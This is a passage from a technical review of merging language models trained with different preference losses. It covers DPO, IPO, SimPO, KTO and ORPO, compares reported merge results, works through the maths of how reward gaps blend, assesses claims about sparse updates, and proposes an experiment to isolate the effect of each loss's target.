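*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) compares merged models directly with their parents, using the much smaller GPT-2 Medium. When a model trained for helpfulness was merged with one trained for harmlessness, the supervised merge fell short of its parents by 0.110 and 0.102 on the two tasks, while the DPO merge fell short by 0.027 and 0.026. When a model trained on UltraFeedback replaced the harmlessness model, the DPO merge fell short by 0.036 and 0.014, compared with 0.096 and 0.030 for the supervised merge. The paper attributes DPO's smaller drops to its concentrating updates on few weights. These results favour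 DPO more clearly than those from Aya do, though a merge can also show a small drop because its parents gained little from training.

Reinforcement learning has a similar advantage on tasks with checkable answers. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models specialized in mathematics, code, instruction following, puzzles or ranking. Across four merging methods, supervised models lost 18% to 22% of their average score, while models trained by reinforcement learning lost 7% to 17%. The weight changes again differed greatly in size, and in mathematics the supervised change was about eight times as long as the one from reinforcement learning.

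### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers often merge models because the objectives conflict during joint training. One company's account, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), reports that training on three different rewards at once kept weakening the model's ability to follow strict instructions. The team instead trained a separate model for each reward from the same starting point, then merged them two at a time by spherical interpolation.

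In another paper with the main title *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on human-preference objectives. They used DPO to train five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on data annotated for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination. They compared 12 existing ways of merging each model's five versions against three ways of mixing the data. Their summary score is the average percentage improvement over the original model on the three objectives.

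| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five parents | +4.2 | −0.8 |
| Best single parent | +9.7 | +0.4 |
| Plain weight averaging | +7.4 | +0.0 |
| Best data mixture | +10.2 | +1.5 |
| TSVM, the best existing merging method | +13.0 | +2.5 |
| RESM, the paper's own method | +15.0 | +3.4 |

Plain averaging beat the average parent on both models, so different objectives did not stop DPO models from merging. Yang and colleagues also describe merging as superior to mixing data, which is true of the best merging methods but not the typical one. On each model, only three of the 12 existing methods beat the best data mixture, and only TSVM did so on both. TSVM splits each weight change into its main directions and makes the directions from different models perpendicular before adding them.

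Most of RESM's large gains on Llama 3 come from OR-Bench, a benchmark about refusals, where the score rose from 27 to 69. The score on a separate safety benchmark fell from 91.2 to 89.9, and helpfulness improved by only 1.4%. Mistral already scored 75 on OR-Bench, so it had much less room to improve.

### Models with overlapping or conflicting objectives

In these experiments, the researchers trained the parent models themselves and knew each one's purpose. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, instead merged public models. For each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they collected 12 fine-tuned versions, with purposes ranging from medicine and Japanese to removing refusals. They merged random subsets of these versions and tested the results on 16 standard benchmarks. The name of at least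 one version suggests it was trained with ORPO, but they did not group the results by training loss.

The table gives the average change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points. Task arithmetic adds a weighted sum of the weight changes to the starting model. Model Stock pulls the average back toward the starting model when the weight changes point in different directions. TSV-Merge is the method that Yang and colleagues call TSVM. Iso-C gives equal strength to every main direction of the combined change.

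| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic, the oldest of these methods, gave worthwhile gains. They were small, but the individual versions averaged 1.1 points worse than the original models, so merging several mediocre models produced a slightly better one. With all 12 merged, task arithmetic also beat the best single version for three of the four base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose best version was unusually strong, it was 0.6 points behind.

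In Yang and colleagues' tests, TSV-Merge did best among the existing methods, but here it got worse as more models were merged. Hitit and colleagues found that TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the starting model than the other methods did, and they argue that these methods need parent models with distinct, well-defined roles. In a separate test with such parents, they merged models specialized in mathematics with models specialized in medicine. The combined model did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's specialists alone.

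## Do the different targets explain how merged models behave?

Two models trained with different losses could merge badly because the losses estimate different things. The best argument for this explanation starts with some calculus. Let g be the gradient, at the starting weights, of the log-probability gap between two responses. If the starting model is also the reference model, a small weight change d produces the gap

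h ≈ g · d.

A merge that adds λd₁ + (1 − λ)d₂ to the starting weights then has the gap

h ≈ λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂.

So averaging two models' weights averages their gaps in log(policy/reference). If both models used the same β, it also averages their implicit rewards. If each model has reached its loss's target, the merged model's gap on every pair is a blend of the two targets.

This holds only for small changes, but it has some practical support. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) show that interpolating nearby weights approximates averaging the models' predictions. They also trained copies of LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning on different reward models and merged them in pairs. The merged models' rewards lay above the straight line between the parents' rewards.

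Averaging models' log-probabilities corresponds exactly to averaging their rewards, however far the models have moved. If π₁ and π₂ are the optimal policies for rewards r₁ and r₂, with the same β and reference model, then multiplying π₁^λ by π₂^(1−λ) and rescaling gives the optimal policy for λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this to combine models token by token as they generate text. With three equally weighted objectives, their method earned 12.8% more reward than averaging the weights. They also show that the best policy for a blended reward need not lie anywhere between the weights of the merged models. Averaging weights therefore takes little compute but is an imperfect way to average rewards.

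The same reasoning applies to merging a model with its starting model, whose gaps are all zero. Keeping a share λ of a DPO model's weight change multiplies its gaps by λ, which changes the target just as replacing β with β/λ would. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to a model's outputs so that a developer can try several values of β without retraining.

### A DPO parent outweighs an IPO parent

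Suppose one parent has reached DPO's target and the other has reached IPO's, both with the same β. The table gives βh for each parent and for an equal merge.

| η | DPO parent | IPO parent | Merge | DPO's share of the merged gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.1 | 0.253 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.4 | 1.299 | 85% |

The developer gave the parents equal weight, but the merged model's gaps come mostly from the DPO parent because log-odds are larger than differences in win rate. Training the IPO parent with a quarter of DPO's β reduces DPO's share to 50% at η = 0.6 and 58% at η = 0.9.

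If both parent models give the same response a higher implicit reward, any average of them does too. So a merge should differ from its parents mainly on pairs where their targets rank the responses differently. The DPO and IPO targets rank responses in the same order when they share a sampling distribution, so merging the two models should change the sizes of the reward gaps but not reverse any of them.

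Losses without a reference model can have targets that differ much more from DPO's. Suppose the reference model gives one 100-token response a total log-probability 50 higher than another 100-token response, and 60% of annotators prefer the first. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's target is a lead of about 37, which is 13 less than the reference model's lead, so a SimPO model has h ≈ −13. A DPO model with β = 0.1 has h ≈ 4. An equal merge of the two would have h ≈ −5, so the first response's lead would be smaller than under the reference model, even though DPO alone increases it.

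The merges of Polish models by Motyka and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Of DPO, KTO and ORPO, only DPO's target keeps the strength of each preference, and the two linear merges whose performance dropped both had a DPO parent.

### The length of the weight change

Spherical merging is harder to reconcile with the targets. Because it moves the weights in the same direction as linear merging, only further, it multiplies every gap by roughly the same factor and leaves the blend of targets as it was. Yet it removed most of the losses that Motyka and colleagues measured. If the blend had caused those losses, they should have survived. (The factor varies somewhat between weight matrices, so this argument is not airtight.)

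That points to the shortening caused by linear merging, which leaves 71% of the length when the parents' weight changes are equally long and perpendicular. But the effect of shortening on behaviour depends on what the parents have in common, because it weakens what only one of them learned. If both parents have a gap of 4 on some pair, linear merging keeps it at 4, even when their weight changes are perpendicular, while spherical merging overshoots to 5.7. If only one parent has the gap, linear merging halves it to 2 and spherical merging gives 2.8.

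The length of the merged weight change doesn't by itself explain which merges suffered, though. Of the three losses, DPO and KTO produced the most similar weight changes, so averaging them should have reduced the length relatively little. Their linear merge still did worse than the linear merge of ORPO and KTO. A simple control would be to shorten the DPO parent's weight change without merging it and see whether its proactivity score falls by a similar amount. Motyka and colleagues do not report such a control.

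### Models that stop before their targets

The calculation for DPO and IPO assumed that both parents had reached their targets. In practice, training usually stops earlier, so the speed of training also matters. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) points out that β controls both the target and the speed. At the start of training, the gradient of a single vote's loss with respect to the gap has magnitude β/2 under DPO and 1/β under IPO. At β = 0.1, these are 0.05 and 10.

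With plain gradient descent and equal learning rates, the IPO parent's weights would initially change 200 times as fast as the other parent's. If both runs stopped early, IPO would dominate the merge even though its targets are smaller. Adam and similar optimizers would remove most of this difference because they rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the two parents would at first contribute about equally. The 80% share in the table is therefore a prediction only for fully trained models.

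Kruzhilov describes DPO's unfinished training with a simple model, in which learning on a pair stops once the pull drops below a tolerance τ. The gap at that point is

h = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the pull is too weak for training to start. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks beyond that. In experiments with Qwen3-4B and plain gradient descent, the KL divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002. It was 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at much smaller values of β the model barely moved. If the target alone had set the distance from the reference, every reduction in β would have moved the model further away.

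One parent can also outweigh another when both use the same loss. *SPO* (2024) describes a merge of two DPO models, one trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The paper's own sequentially trained model beat the merge 79% of the time on a helpfulness test but only 41% on a safety test. The researchers infer that the harmlessness model dominated the merge. This inference is indirect because they did not compare the merge with its parents, but different loss targets cannot explain any imbalance, since both parents used DPO.

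### Direction

The Polish models are evidence against the idea that different losses push the weights in incompatible directions, since the pair with the most similar directions merged worse than a less similar pair. Motyka and colleagues also conclude that lower similarity did not make models incompatible.

The direction of the weight change is also a poor guide to which loss produced a model. Nikolich and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold in supervised training made the weight change only about three times longer but also rotated it, with a cosine of about 0.55 between the old and new directions. The source of the training text mattered even more. When they trained with GRPO on solutions the model produced itself during training, instead of a stronger model's, the cosine with supervised fine-tuning fell from about 0.74 to 0.025. DPO's nearly perpendicular direction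 could therefore come as much from its learning rate and choice of pairs as from its loss.

### How long the parents trained

Training duration can determine whether a merge succeeds, even when the loss function stays the same. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to produce specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. For each specialist, they found the number of training steps that gave the lowest validation loss. They then merged the five specialists at eight stages of training, from a quarter of that number of steps to five times that number.

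Simple averaging worked best with undertrained specialists, mostly those trained for a quarter to three quarters of the optimal duration. With specialists trained for five times the optimal duration, its accuracy fell by 14 to 23 percentage points. TIES, which drops small and conflicting weight changes, worked best with overtrained specialists and gained 2.5 to 8.7 points over its score at the optimal duration.

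In mathematics, the original 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.6%. Averaging the specialists gave 64.8% at the earliest stage of training, 45.6% when each specialist had its lowest validation loss, and 20.3% at the end. Averaging can therefore produce a model worse than the original, even when every specialist is at its lowest validation loss.

The loss barrier between specialists grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35. From this, Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesize that long training adds idiosyncratic changes, which TIES filters out and averaging keeps. They note that an earlier study of smaller models found that overtraining hurt TIES too. Their result also fits poorly with a simple explanation based on length, because averaging got worse with longer training, which presumably produced longer weight changes.

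All of these specialists came from supervised training, so the study doesn't directly test preference losses, but it does reveal a weakness in comparisons between them. Even with the same learning rate and batch size, as in the Polish experiments, DPO, KTO and ORPO may approach their minima at different rates. Two parent models trained for the same number of steps can therefore be at quite different stages of training, and that alone could make the merged model worse.

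### Sparse updates from DPO

Sasaki and Sato offer a more detailed account of why DPO models merge well. They argue that DPO changes few weights, so that models trained for different purposes rarely interfere with one another. The argument has four steps:

1. Near the starting weights, βh for training pair i is approximately Φᵢ · d. Here Φᵢ is β times the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. Fitting DPO is then ordinary logistic regression.
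2. Each pair pushes the weights along its own Φᵢ, with strength σ(−βh). This strength fades as the chosen response's lead grows, so the total weight change is a sum of the Φᵢ, with the largest multiples for the pairs that stayed difficult longest.
3. Suppose some weight change orders every training pair as labelled. As training continues, the direction of d approaches the *maximum-margin* direction, which makes the smallest lead among all the pairs as large as possible for a given length. Only the hardest pairs, called support pairs, determine this direction.
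4. The chosen and rejected responses often share text, and the gradients of shared tokens cancel in Φᵢ. (For a shared opening the cancellation is exact, because each token has the same context in both responses.) Most entries of Φᵢ should therefore be close to zero.

If a few pairs determine the weight change and each affects few weights, the weight change should be sparse as well.

Sasaki and Sato tested both kinds of sparsity. They added up each pair's pushing strength over training and calculated the top tenth's share of the total across 1,000 pairs. In two GPT-2 models, that share rose from 11% to 40–44% over 1,000 passes through the data. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it rose to 44–52% within three passes. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, 91–95% of the entries in a representative Φᵢ were near zero, compared with 4–20% for supervised training, which uses only the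 chosen response's gradient.

Sasaki and Sato then measured interference as the inner product of one task's training direction with the average Φ for another task. In GPT-2, interference was 11 to 35 times lower for DPO than for supervised training. DPO models also lost less performance than supervised models when merged in GPT-2. Because they tuned the length of each merged weight change on validation data, shortening these changes cannot easily explain the difference.

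The interference figures need a correction, however, because the definition of Φ includes a factor of β for DPO but not for supervised training. If β was 0.1, this factor accounts for a tenfold reduction, leaving a difference of only 1.1 to 3.5 times. The paper also reports a measure that does not depend on β, the overlap between two tasks among the 1% of weights with the largest average gradients. This overlap was 11% to 25% for DPO and 49% to 68% for supervised training. So the tasks seem to share fewer important weights under DPO, but the advantage is probably much smaller than the uncorrected figures imply.

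The theorem also guarantees less sparsity than the experiments found. For GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs, the bound allows up to 11 support pairs. If each pair affected a different 5% of the weights, together they would affect more than half of the weights.

### Is the sparsity specific to DPO?

Other preference losses also leave most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

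| Loss | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|
| DPO | 81% and 95% |
| KTO | 81% and 96% |
| SimPO | 87% |
| ORPO | 77% |

The training data seem to matter more than the loss. DPO left only about 7% of the weights unchanged when the responses were unlike those the model would produce itself, while supervised training on the model's own correct solutions left 91% unchanged. Even when two models each change few weights, they can change some of the same ones. For a DPO model and a model trained by reinforcement learning on different data, the weights changed in both made up 59% of those changed in one and 33% of those changed in the other, compared with 23% and 13% expected by chance.

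Rounding may explain part of the sparsity. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. A weight of 0.02 needs a change of about 0.00008 to register, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of gradient entries were non-zero when they trained models with GRPO, yet about 99% of the rounded weights did not change in a given step. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticizes the fixed cutoff that Mukherjee and colleagues used and accounts for rounding instead. It still finds that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training.

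Sasaki and Sato measured the gradients before any training, so rounding cannot explain what they found there. But because of rounding, a sparse weight change is weak evidence for their mechanism.

### Movement and target

Even if the mechanism is correct, it describes how a loss changes the weights, not what the loss estimates. Adding SimPO's margin to DPO inflates the target but doesn't change the maximum-margin direction, because a fixed offset becomes negligible as the gaps grow. Conversely, the Savage loss has the same target as DPO, the log-odds, but has a much smaller gradient on badly misranked pairs.

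The maximum-margin argument assumes that some weight change orders every pair as labelled. In that case DPO's gaps grow without limit, as they do with one-off labels, so DPO does not estimate log-odds.

Sasaki and Sato leave IPO and KTO outside their analysis, but the formulas show which parts would carry over:

- IPO depends on the same difference between two log-probabilities, so the gradients of shared tokens cancel just as they do in DPO. Its squared loss keeps pulling on every pair until the gap reaches a fixed lead, so a few hard pairs would not come to dominate in the same way.
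- SimPO has a logistic loss, so the maximum-margin argument applies with its own gradients. Cancellation is incomplete when lengths differ, because SimPO divides by length. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, half of the chosen response's gradient on a shared opening remains.
- KTO handles responses one at a time, so nothing cancels within an example. If the data came from pairs and the two weights are equal, shared openings cancel across the two examples at the start of training, and less completely later. With unpaired data there may be nothing to cancel.

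If this mechanism is right, ORPO models should merge relatively badly, because ORPO's likelihood term raises the chosen response's probability as supervised training does, without cancellation. But in the Polish experiments, the linear merges of ORPO with KTO and of two ORPO models had the best overall results.

### An experiment that would decide

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have isolated the effect of the target. Motyka and colleagues used three preference losses on the same data, but without known preference probabilities or matched lengths. Sasaki and Sato, like Nikolich and colleagues, included only one preference loss, DPO.

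In a decisive experiment, researchers would set the level of agreement on each pair themselves, at say 60%, 90% or 99%. They would draw many simulated votes on each pair and train separate copies of one model on the same votes with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss. Before merging the copies, they would measure h on every pair to confirm that the copies had approached their different targets. Checking the loss value alone wouldn't be enough, because Kruzhilov found DPO runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

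They would then rescale the weight changes to equal length. Rescaling after training is better than adjusting the learning rate, because adjusting the learning rate also changes the direction of the weight changes. DPO and the hinge loss would make the most informative pair, because their targets differ most in shape. Suppose the preference pairs share no responses, and the two rescaled parents happen to have the same h on pairs with 90% agreement. The table gives the predicted values of h, multiplied by DPO's original β.

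| η | DPO parent | Hinge parent | Merge, if targets blend | DPO parent shortened to 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.20 | 3.40 | 3.25 |

If the targets blend, merging triples the DPO parent's gap on the weakest preferences, leaves the middle gap unchanged and reduces the largest by a quarter. Shortening reduces all three gaps by the same proportion. If the merged gaps match neither column, the linear approximation has probably failed, and the angle between the parents is a more plausible explanation.

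Agreement with the blended column would not show that the targets cause poor merges. If they do, the merged model's answers should get worse mainly on prompts where its parents' gaps disagree, and by more than in merges of two models trained with the same loss from different seeds. Repeating the merges at several stages of training would show whether the length of training produces the same pattern. Researchers who already have DPO, KTO and ORPO models could start by checking whether each merged gap is close to the average of the parents' gaps, which requires no new training.
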